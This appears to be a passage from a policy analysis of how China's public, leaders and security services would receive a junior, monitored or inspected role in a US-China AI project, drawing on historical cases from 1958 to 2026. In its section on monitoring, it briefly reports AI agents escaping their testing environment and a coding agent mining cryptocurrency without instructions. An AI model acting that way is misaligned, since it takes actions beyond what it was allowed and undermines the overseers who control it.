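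Chinese state media encouraged the public to be angry at the United States. A foreign ministry spokesman called the WHO's plan a product of political manipulation, and *Global Times*' "China says 'no' to US smears over COVID-19" presented the plan as serving an American theory. *Global Times* also promoted an open letter asking the WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory, and claimed that more than 20 million people had signed it within a few weeks.

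Accepting the audit would therefore have been awkward for Beijing at home, since state media had told people the laboratory theory was a foreign smear. But there's no sign that any Chinese leader wanted to accept it and was deterred by public opinion. Beijing had enough reason to refuse anyway, because an unfavourable finding could have made the party responsible for millions of deaths, and foreign governments might have demanded compensation. Beijing has also remained unhelpful in less public settings. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said China still hadn't provided much of the information the group had asked for, including early genetic sequences and details of laboratory safety.

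Comparing the WHO's experience with the OPCW's chemical inspections suggests that an international organisation's involvement isn't enough to make inspection acceptable to China, which is a member of both bodies. The OPCW's routine inspections check the same things in every member state, and China can usually expect to pass.

### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

The closest recent case to an American inspection inside China involves the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks the auditors of all companies that sell shares in the United States, in more than 50 jurisdictions. Chinese authorities obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). Sassi, Hung and Leung trace the stalemate to Chinese concerns about letting any outside regulator, even one from Hong Kong, inspect the audits of Chinese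 companies (*US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement*, 2022).

In 2020 Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The ban threatened about 200 Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) puts the value of their American-listed securities at about $1.5 trillion.

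Beijing signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that the PCAOB and China's securities regulator described differently. The PCAOB said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, would see complete audit papers, and would have direct access to staff for interviews. China's securities regulator stressed that the agreement gave both countries' regulators the same rights. It added that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators and interview people with Chinese officials taking part. Chinese media repeated this account, presenting the agreement to readers at home as cooperation between equals.

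The inspections took place in Hong Kong, although the agreement also covered firms in mainland China. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked there for about nine weeks from September 2022 and examined audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. Choosing Hong Kong kept American officials out of mainland offices, which probably made the arrangement less conspicuous. But the choice may have been mostly practical, because mainland China still had strict quarantine rules then.

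In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed, but warned that Chinese authorities would have to keep granting access in 2023 and beyond (CCH 2022).

Beijing may also have protected some of its most sensitive companies in advance. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil firms PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The companies gave commercial reasons, but leaving also limited what American inspectors could learn about them in future.

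There was little public anger in China, where few people care about audit papers and investors had wanted a settlement. The threat of losing access to American capital explains the agreement better than public opinion does, since Beijing resisted for years while refusing had few consequences and gave way when the trading ban drew near.

### The compliance team inside ZTE

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE had far less choice than the country's securities regulators. In 2017 it admitted to breaking American export controls by sending equipment to Iran and North Korea. The US Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved, and in April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. Within a month ZTE had stopped most of its business because it depended on American chips and software.

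Donald Trump announced in May that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Under the settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, and replaced its board and senior managers. It also had to host and pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. The Commerce Department would select the team, which would report to both the department and ZTE. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, described this as embedding an American-chosen compliance department in the company.

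The terms for ZTE, a company partly owned by the Chinese state, were one-sided and very public. Some Chinese internet users called them humiliating, while others blamed ZTE, whose chairman apologised to staff and customers. State media and officials concluded that China had to make its own chips, and Xi told an audience in April to give up illusions and rely on themselves.

Beijing accepted the monitors anyway because ZTE, which employed about 75,000 people, might not have survived without the deal. The government could also present the monitoring as one company's punishment for breaking the rules, which would have been harder to do with American monitors in a ministry.

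The backlash did not threaten the settlement, but it strengthened the case for preventing Washington from ever doing this again. Accepting a monitored role under pressure can therefore make later cooperation less likely, even without street protests.

### Mao and the joint submarine fleet

Sixty years earlier, when China was far weaker, Beijing had refused terms offered by an ally, the Soviet Union. In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed that the two countries build a radio station in China to contact submarines in the Pacific. Moscow would pay about 70 million of the 110 million roubles it would cost. Mao Zedong wanted the station and was willing to share its use, but he insisted that China pay for it and own it (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024, *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*).

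Then China asked for help building its navy. On 21 July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, responded by proposing a joint fleet, owned equally by the two countries, that would use ports on the Chinese coast. Mao was furious. At a second meeting the next day he lectured Yudin for about five hours, according to Pantsov and Pivovarov.

According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), Mao asked at the second meeting whether Moscow would also like joint ownership of China's army, farms and schools. He recalled the joint companies that Stalin had imposed and the Soviet naval base at Port Arthur, and said it was not in China's interest to play a minor role. He also said his government "cannot explain to the people" the proposals for the radio station and the fleet.

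Mao was open to some military cooperation. He said Soviet forces could use Chinese ports in wartime, but they would serve under Chinese command on Chinese soil. Chinese forces would have the same right to operate in the Soviet Union. He wanted that right in writing even if China never used it, because it was a matter of equality.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair relations. He denied that he had intended a joint fleet and blamed Yudin for misunderstanding his instructions. Mao told him that China would not agree to a joint fleet even if it had to do without nuclear submarines for ten thousand years, according to the Wilson Center's *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, Hall of Huaizhentan [Beijing]* (1958). On 3 August the defence ministers signed an agreement to build the radio station on Chinese terms.

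Public opinion can hardly have forced this refusal, because the talks were secret and the public knew nothing about the proposals. Mao said he couldn't explain them to the people, the same argument Deng Xiaoping used with Japanese officials in 1987. Mao may have been partly sincere, since he also believed that publishing the Soviet requests would embarrass his government.

Other Chinese leaders don't seem to have forced the refusal either. Zhou Enlai said the Politburo agreed unanimously, but he said so in front of Mao, when disagreeing would have been risky. According to the minutes, Mao pointed to his colleagues and said that he alone was angry. The refusal is good evidence that a Chinese leader's own nationalism can stop a deal without public pressure.

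The quarrel over the fleet was only one of the reasons China received less Soviet military help. In February 1959 Moscow agreed to help with conventional submarines but not nuclear ones, and in June it cancelled its promise to help China build an atomic bomb. Khrushchev later wrote that the Soviet side had underestimated the Chinese leaders' national feelings.

### One percent of the human genome

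China was delighted to take a small part in the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Chinese scientists joined in September 1999, late in the project, and took responsibility for about 1 percent of the sequence, on chromosome 3. The United States and Britain did most of the work. China was the only developing country among the six members, which also included Japan, France and Germany.

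When the members announced a working draft in June 2000, Chinese media celebrated the country's contribution. Scientists and officials still speak proudly of the "1 percent project". The institute that did much of the work, now called BGI, grew into one of the world's largest genomics companies.

A 1 percent share of the Human Genome Project did not look humiliating because China had started from nothing and was joining a group of rich countries. Nobody inspected Chinese laboratories for forbidden work. Members published their sequences within a day for anyone to use, so China would have had the data without joining. Joining gave its scientists training and equipment, and gave China public credit alongside the leading scientific powers.

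A 1 percent share, at the bottom of the list, might please people less today than it did in 2000, when it was a sign that China was catching up. The China Pulse surveys suggest that many Chinese now think of their country as one of two leading powers. In a field where China was already second, such a small share would look like a demotion.

### A small share of ITER, equal to America's

China's membership in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a better guide to how China behaves as an established scientific power. China joined the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement in 2006 with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Union, as host, pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9 percent each.

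China is therefore junior to the Europeans but formally equal to the Americans. Members contribute mostly by making parts of the reactor, and all of them get access to the resulting technology. In 2019 a consortium led by a Chinese company won a major contract to assemble the reactor's core. Chinese media cover ITER mainly as a scientific achievement, and it has drawn no notable nationalist opposition.

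Fusion research for power stations has limited military use, and the ITER reactor is in Europe, so membership doesn't bring foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China has also built its own fusion machines while taking part in ITER. A government with an independent programme can more easily accept a small share of an international one, because its future in the field doesn't depend on decisions it can't control.

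### Galileo and BeiDou

The partnership failed in satellite navigation, which is much more useful to an army. In 2003 China agreed to join Galileo, the European Union's planned alternative to the American GPS, and promised to invest €200 million. Europe wanted money and a large market, while China wanted technology and a system that Washington couldn't switch off.

China soon found that it had little control over Galileo. The Europeans kept it out of the encrypted service, which governments and armed forces would use, and their reorganisation of the project ended China's role in managing it. They had security reasons, and the United States had lobbied against sharing sensitive technology with Beijing. China launched the first satellite of a new generation of its own navigation system, BeiDou, in April 2007 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

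China launched two experimental BeiDou satellites in 2000, three years before its Galileo agreement with Europe, and might have built a global system anyway. But Europe's restrictions gave China one less reason to rely on a foreign system.

Public opinion had little to do with the break, since few people had followed the partnership. Nationalism became a factor afterwards, when dependence on a foreign system became a grievance that helped justify a Chinese one. Chinese media have traced BeiDou's origins to the *Yinhe*, claiming that the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal in 1993, and have called the incident an "unforgettable humiliation".

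### Comparing the cases

The table compares the nine cases. Its ratings of visibility and military sensitivity are rough judgements, and another reader might set some of them a step higher or lower.

| Case | Reciprocity | Multilateral cover | Visibility in China | Military sensitivity | Benefit to China | Reaction in China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yinhe* search, 1993 | None | Partial: Saudi-led | High | Low | Cleared of the charge | Anger at US, some at Jiang | Accepted under pressure |
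| Chemical inspections, since 1997 | Full | Yes | Low | Moderate | Supervision of Japan, trade | Official pride | Accepted |
| WHO second phase, 2021 | None | Yes | High | Moderate | Little | State-led anger at US | Refused |
| Audit inspections, 2022 | Formal | No | Low | Low to moderate | Access to US investors | Little | Accepted under pressure |
| ZTE monitors, 2018 | None | No | High | Moderate | Survival of the company | Humiliation, calls for own chips | Accepted under pressure |
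| Soviet fleet and radio station, 1958 | Half ownership, Soviet technology | No | None: secret | High | Naval technology | Anger from Mao | Fleet refused, station built on Chinese terms |
| Human Genome Project, 1999 | Shared data | Yes | High | Low | Skills and status | Pride | Joined |
| ITER, 2006 | Same share as US | Yes | Moderate | Low | Fusion technology | Favourable | Joined |
| Galileo, 2003 | Unequal access | Partial: EU project | Low | High | Technology, less reliance on GPS | Little at the time | Joined, then built BeiDou |

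Beijing accepted foreign inspectors or a junior role whenever the arrangement brought a clear benefit and did not give foreigners control over something with high military value. The benefit was often relief from American pressure. Without that relief, ZTE would have collapsed and Chinese companies would have lost their American listings. A large benefit wasn't enough by itself. Mao gave up Soviet help with nuclear submarines rather than share a fleet with the Soviets. Galileo is an intermediate case, because China joined a militarily sensitive project and then found that it couldn't have the sensitive part.

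Reciprocity seems to affect how Chinese people feel about a deal more than whether Beijing accepts it. Beijing accepted the *Yinhe* search and the ZTE settlement even though neither gave China matching rights, but those two cases left the most resentment. The hundreds of reciprocal chemical inspections have left hardly any.

Multilateral cover helped China accept inspectors in several cases but not in the WHO's, probably because Beijing also considered what the visitors might find. It was confident that the *Yinhe* carried no chemical weapons ingredients and that most chemical plants would pass, but it may not have known what an audit in Wuhan would find. Even if it was sure that the laboratories were not at fault, it had little reason to expect foreigners to accept an innocent explanation.

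Publicity didn't prevent China from accepting an arrangement, and it did no harm when the news was flattering. The genome project was popular because people heard about it. Publicity was a problem mainly when foreigners were monitoring or punishing China.

None of the cases meets Chubb's standard for public influence, which requires evidence that someone in power wanted a softer policy than the public did. In 1993 some hardliners disliked the search of the *Yinhe*, but it went ahead. In 1958 and 2021, the leaders themselves appear to have wanted to refuse. Concern about opinion is easier to see in how Beijing arranged and described what it accepted. Saudi officials led the *Yinhe* search, American auditors worked in Hong Kong, and Chinese regulators emphasised reciprocity. Leaders may have wanted these arrangements to protect their own pride or for practical reasons, but each arrangement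 would also have made criticism at home easier to answer.

### Why nine cases are weak evidence

There are too few cases to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. The chemical inspections are reciprocal, multilateral and little known, and any of the three might explain why they are uncontroversial. No American team has inspected a Chinese military site on equal terms, and China has never accepted continuous foreign monitoring of its most advanced technology.

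Leaders also avoid deals they expect to be unpopular. As an invented example, suppose that foreigners make 20 proposals and Chinese leaders expect ten of them to cause a backlash. The leaders quietly reject nine of those ten before negotiations begin, which leaves few records, and accept the tenth along with nine of the other ten. Fear of the public has stopped nine proposals, but historians will find ten agreements, only one of which was likely to cause trouble at home, and might conclude that the public rarely objects.

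Conditions in China have also changed since several of these cases. China had no internet under Mao in 1958, few Chinese were online in 1993, and social media hardly existed when China joined Galileo. A photograph of American officials going through a Chinese company's files could now reach hundreds of millions of people within hours, though censors would also have better tools to stop it. Jiang also had to answer to colleagues who were more independent than Xi's are.

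Only the decisions on the WHO, ZTE and company audits were made under Xi. He accepted American supervision in the two cases where refusing would have damaged a major company or cut many others off from American investors. He refused the WHO's audit, which offered China almost nothing. This pattern fits a leader who weighs material gains and losses and can manage public opinion, but three decisions are too few to rule out that he sometimes fears it.

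## How a junior, monitored or inspected AI role would be received

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in 2024 and then stopped. The Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese broader ones, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume the talks. American officials hoped for a round devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September, and for a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. Instead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks in New York, according to state television (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

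After the Washington summit, the two governments announced the AI dialogue and incident channel in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising another exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promising one "in November 2026". Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

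Trump then ruled out anything closer. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September, adding that China wanted to stop American progress (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, the official account of the summit by Xinhua reporters 李 and 颜 (2026), gave Chinese readers a different impression of him. It reported him as saying that AI affected humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

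The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Trump favoured more cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. But he told Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

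It's unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The Chinese account mentions no separate session or new AI mechanism, only an intention to draft an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Bessent claimed one concrete result, that both presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). This was friendlier than his September remarks, but working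 together on safety rules would involve far less cooperation than sharing a laboratory.

So far, the open refusal of joint work has come from Washington. That is only weak evidence that Beijing would accept it, since Xi hasn't publicly proposed building AI together either. In September he said the two countries should "各展所长", each make use of its own strengths, instead of guarding against each other, which sounds more like two friendly programmes than a single one. Trump's refusal also lets Xi call for cooperation without having to show the Chinese public any terms.

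### Technology as a source of pride and grievance

In May 2018, a few weeks after Washington cut off ZTE's supplies, Chinese internet users began calling the computer maker Lenovo a traitor. They were angry about votes in an international standards body in 2016, when companies were choosing how 5G networks would correct transmission errors. In an early round, Lenovo had supported the method backed by the American company Qualcomm over the one backed by Huawei. Lenovo replied that it had later voted for Huawei's method, and Huawei publicly thanked it for its support. The attacks continued, and Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, co-signed an open letter urging staff to defend the company's honour.

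Lenovo's critics objected that a Chinese company had voted with an American one, though few of them could have explained the error-correcting codes at issue. An AI agreement's technical obscurity may likewise not protect it from public anger for long. But the critics blamed Lenovo rather than the government. A company that hosted foreign inspectors might also take much of the blame at first, though the government could later be blamed for allowing the inspections.

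DeepSeek gave people something to boast about, whereas the Lenovo affair and ZTE's near-collapse were both about Chinese weakness. In January 2025 the small Hangzhou company released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one at a much lower price, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, suggested that DeepSeek's work might change the nation's destiny. In February the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that Xi held with leading entrepreneurs. The official press still uses the company's name as shorthand for Chinese success. In June 2026 Global Times promised more "DeepSeek moments" and asked whether the United States would keep building walls or learn, in a headline that appears beside its article *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026).

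The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip followed later in 2025. Nvidia had designed this weakened chip to comply with American controls on exports to China. Washington blocked the sales in April and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States wasn't selling China even its third-best technology. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track them or switch them off, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that some officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

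Beijing had several possible reasons for this, such as real security worries and wanting to help Chinese chip makers. Still, the episode suggests that officials will reject useful American technology, or at least make a show of doing so, when Americans describe it as second-rate. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the better H200 under licence, but Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

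Ownership can also become a national issue. Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Chinese government evidently still claimed authority over the sale even though Manus had moved abroad. It would have a stronger claim over a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou whose models and staff were about to join a project that Washington controlled.

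On 8 September 2026, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. China's commerce ministry defended the practice, known as distillation, as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished the laboratories. A few days later, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown of AI development, and Chinese state media described the proposal as a ploy to hold China back. Amodei had made that charge easier to make by also advocating tighter controls on China's access to chips.

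Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The timing fitted a complaint that China Daily (中国日报) had made a few days earlier. Its Chinese-language editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

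Nationalists can therefore use technology to argue against a joint project in two ways. They can say that China is too successful to need it, or that Washington wants to keep China weak and can't be trusted as a partner. These arguments aren't very consistent with each other, but a blogger can easily use both.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials talk readily about AI risks and dialogue but hardly ever mention inspection. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the autumn summits mentions verification, inspectors or joint development. Before the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, the Phoenix news site told Chinese readers that Bessent hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). Both ideas let each government decide what to disclose.

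Officials have been clearer about who should write the rules. At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new dialogue was closer to the American model of AI governance and asked if China's position had shifted (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel. He said China would also talk to Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

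Xi repeated that last phrase in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account says both presidents agreed to build the relationship on it. The Chinese word used for reciprocity, 对等, suggests treatment on an equal footing. Because the phrase doesn't specify how many votes or inspections would be fair, it's closer to bluster than to a vow, and breaking it would probably bring only a small audience cost. But officials could readily use it to justify mutual inspection, and critics could quote it against anything one-sided.

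In July 2026 China formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 28 other countries and based it in Shanghai. Beijing could propose that this body house a joint project or an inspectorate. Chinese nationalists would probably be delighted, since China would be the host, but Washington would be unhappy.

Some Chinese scholars have gone further than officials. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. In Venice in September 2024, he, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western scientists in calling for research into how states could verify each other's AI safety claims. Nobody seems to have treated these scientists as traitors for it, though supporting research on verification is much easier than supporting visits by foreign inspectors.

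Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University predicted that the two governments might take separate steps on safety and share somewhat more information, but would probably not set up a joint working group. He thought going further might require "some accident or crisis". An accident could also make cooperation easier for Xi to defend at home. If an AI system had just shut down hospitals in both countries, officials could present monitoring as protection for Chinese people, and critics would find it harder to call it a favour to Washington. But if the system was American, many people would ask why the inspectors were going to China.

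Surveys add little evidence about how the public would receive a joint AI project. Most China Pulse respondents saw shared interests with the United States in technological innovation, but that category could include anything from cancer research to batteries, and people who see a shared interest might still object to China holding a minority vote.

### A junior role

If China joined the project in Forethought's draft treaty, the Chinese public would mostly notice that Washington had 52 percent of the votes and that China could have at most 23 percent. These figures are easy to understand and fit in a headline, and censors couldn't easily make them look equal. The public would see little else of the arrangement, because the project's data centres would be in other countries and no foreigner would need to enter a Chinese one.

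The people most likely to object publicly are those who took pride in DeepSeek. They would ask why China should buy a small share in an American project when its own laboratories were doing so well. Some companies would quietly agree. Chinese chip makers have gained customers because of American export controls and would lose some if American chips became freely available. Chinese laboratories are pursuing superintelligence as eagerly as American ones, and their founders might not want to become minor suppliers to someone else's project.

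Officials could promise that American chips and knowledge would help China to lead later, or talk about "each using its own strengths". But the argument about chips is weaker than it was when Forethought made access to them a main benefit of membership. Chinese officials have spent more than a year telling companies that they can do without American chips, so announcing that the chips were worth a subordinate position would be awkward.

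China may never be both confident enough to sign an AI agreement and weak enough to accept a junior role in it. Its computing power is only about a seventh of America's by one estimate, so it could gain a lot from joining. But Beijing has long resisted one-to-one negotiations with Washington in areas where it thinks it is behind, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. If Chinese laboratories catch up, Beijing will negotiate with more confidence, but a junior role will look more insulting and bring fewer benefits. An adviser to the Chinese government thinks this change has begun, and that impressive Chinese models released since April may have removed the need to link AI talks to chips.

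Mao's refusal of a joint submarine fleet with the Soviet Union is probably the closest precedent for a junior role under the United States, although Moscow had at least proposed equal ownership. China's participation in Galileo, the European satellite navigation project, is a good guide to what might happen after China signed an agreement. If American security officials kept Chinese engineers away from the most capable models, Beijing might stay for the training and technology while building its own system, and then leave.

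The same modest share would be easier for China to accept under an international body. China belongs to ITER, where its share equals America's. It also accepts unequal votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where it has about 6 percent and the United States has more than 16, enough to block the biggest decisions alone. Chinese officials complain about the IMF's votes, but China has not left over them. The IMF divides votes by a formula that applies to every member, so China's share can grow with its economy, and no Chinese leader has to defend it as a deal with Washington. A joint AI project could copy this by tying votes to each country's contributions. Chinese negotiators would like the chance to increase their share, but American negotiators might refuse for that reason.

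A junior role under Washington would therefore probably be widely disliked in China, but one under an international body with a common formula would cause much less trouble.

### A monitored role

Sensors and usage reports are much less visible to the public than votes. Pictures of a power meter in a server hall would interest few people, and most of the data would pass between specialists. The incident channel is already a very mild form of monitoring, because each country decides what to report. Chinese media covered it openly, so officials apparently didn't expect it to embarrass them.

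Nationalist objections would start with American-designed equipment. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip in 2025, American legislators had been proposing that exported chips verify their own location. Verification researchers want security features in chips for a different purpose, but a nationalist could call both kinds of feature backdoors. Beijing would have to explain why a device that its own regulator had treated as dangerous was now safe, much as it had to explain its reversal on zero-COVID.

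Security officials would probably object before the public did, because they would study the equipment first. Technology firms would worry about their code and customers. Online nationalists might join in only after a leak or an accusation, and they would already have a familiar term for their objection.

Xi already says that AI must stay under human control, and this is Beijing's best argument for monitoring. China also has its own reasons to want such control. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped from their testing environment. In 2025 Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. Officials could present monitoring as an extension of safety checks that China needed anyway. It would help if Chinese engineers had built some of the equipment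 and could take all of it apart.

One-sided monitoring by the United States would resemble the compliance team inside ZTE, except that ZTE had admitted breaking the law. If the Chinese government accepted the same treatment for its whole AI industry, it would seem to be admitting guilt on the industry's behalf. Reciprocal monitoring, in which sensors in Texas sent Beijing the same data that sensors in Guizhou sent Washington, would largely remove this objection but not the worry about espionage.

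An international body could make monitoring even more acceptable by collecting the data itself and treating every member alike. The closest precedent is the nuclear test ban stations in China, which are good evidence that Beijing can accept permanent measuring equipment. They are weaker evidence that it would allow such equipment into its best laboratories, because AI monitors, unlike the stations, would measure work inside Chinese companies.

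### An inspected role

Visits by foreign inspectors would be the most visible of these arrangements and would give critics the most material. The reaction would depend heavily on who sent the inspectors and whether they also visited other countries. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the earlier cases, since nobody has tested any of these arrangements for AI.

| Who sends inspectors | Where they go | Closest case | Likely public reaction |
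|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China only | *Yinhe* search | Widespread anger, some of it at Xi |
| United States and China | Each other's sites | Audit agreement, in its formal equality | Divided, with pride in inspecting America |
| International body | China only | WHO's second phase | Anger, probably led by state media |
| International body | All members | Chemical inspections | Little, unless inspectors accuse China |

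One-sided American inspection is the arrangement closest to the foreign-run customs service that educated Chinese people remember. The only argument officials could easily make for it is that China has nothing to hide and will prove its accusers wrong, as it did when the ship *Yinhe* was searched. That argument works for a single search, but inspectors who returned every month would look like supervisors, and each clean result would lead people to ask why they kept coming. Beijing has accepted one-sided American terms when the alternative was worse, so it might accept inspection if Washington could threaten something as valuable as ZTE's survival. But American chip controls are already strict, so Washington has less left to threaten.

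Chinese propagandists would quickly notice that mutual inspection could involve far more visits to American data centres than to Chinese ones. If each country received visits in proportion to its computing power, and America had seven times as much as China, 70 of every 80 visits would be in the United States and ten in China. State television could show Chinese officials walking through the most advanced data centres in America, which might please even some of the people who disliked the inspections in China.

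If inspections were reciprocal, American television would show Chinese inspectors in American laboratories. Trump said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", and the FBI has accused Chinese laboratories of taking data from American ones even without inspections. Congress would probably fight harder against Chinese inspectors than the Chinese public would against American ones under a reciprocal arrangement. Washington may therefore find it hardest to defend the arrangement that Beijing could defend most easily. If an American negotiator drops reciprocity to satisfy Congress, the rest of the deal becomes more humiliating for China.

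Using inspectors from an international body would partly solve this problem. China would still have foreign officials at its sites, but they would answer to an organisation in which it had a vote. Guo's insistence on the United Nations as the main channel would support this arrangement. Beijing could also ask to exclude American nationals from teams visiting its most sensitive sites, or to have Chinese officials accompany every team.

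Such a body would lose much of this advantage if its inspectors visited only China or started with an accusation. Chinese officials described the WHO's proposed audit of laboratories in Wuhan as having both features. An AI inspectorate should therefore begin with routine visits to all members, long before anyone suspects a violation. A later challenge inspection in China, prompted by something such as a suspicious spike in electricity use, would still be unpopular, but officials could point out that the United States is subject to the same procedure.

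### Would the security services stop it first?

All of this assumes that an agreement gets far enough for the public to react. Many analysts would doubt that, because they would expect the security services to reject foreign access to Chinese AI and Xi to agree with them. Nationalist bloggers would then have no agreement to protest.

Recent statements support this view. In an essay on AI published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated content to spread political rumours and warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but didn't mention the coming talks with Washington. Chinese leaders also suspect that American talk of safety is a pretext for preserving a technological lead. Anyone who believes that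 will see an inspector as a spy or a saboteur, whichever country the inspector's employer is from.

American suspicion makes the problem worse. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial AI dialogues between academics and retired officials. If each side thinks the other uses such dialogues for espionage, it will probably expect inspectors with access to its data centres to spy too.

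Beijing's decision-making also gives objectors many chances to stop a proposal early. Several agencies oversee AI, and Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier talks, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" doesn't suit such a new subject. Officials who must follow a script can't explore whether an inspection plan might work. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the party might set up a leading group on AI, the kind of committee that Xi often chairs. That would make it easier for Xi either to overrule a ministry or to refuse a proposal.

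Beijing did accept chemical inspections and, eventually, American access to audit files, so it can set aside security objections when the benefits are large and negotiators limit what the inspectors see. Xi's agreement to the incident channel and the AI dialogue, in the same month as Chen's essay, is weak evidence that he would overrule Chen on inspections, because neither gives foreigners access to anything.

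An invented example shows how much the order of objections matters. Suppose foreigners propose 100 versions of an inspected role. The security services persuade Xi to reject 80, and he rejects half of the remaining 20 because he fears the public's reaction, so he accepts ten. If the public stopped caring, he would accept 20. If the security services stopped objecting but the public still cared, he would accept 50. In this case, a negotiator should spend most of their effort on protecting secrets and worry about humiliation afterwards.

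Counter-intelligence officers would have less to fear from a junior role without inspections, because no foreigner would enter a Chinese data centre. The army might still dislike depending on American systems. The allocation of votes would be the obvious insult. Public opinion and Xi's own pride are therefore most likely to matter for the junior role, and secrecy for the inspected one. A monitored role falls somewhere between the two, depending on how much the monitoring equipment can reveal.

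Reciprocity makes inspection less humiliating but doesn't prevent theft, since an American inspector who can steal a model's code in Shenzhen can do so just as easily while a Chinese inspector is visiting Virginia. China's security services might still value the Virginia visit for what their own people could learn. To reduce the risk of theft in China, negotiators would need sealed equipment, limits on where visitors can go, and tests showing that the monitors can't leak anything important.

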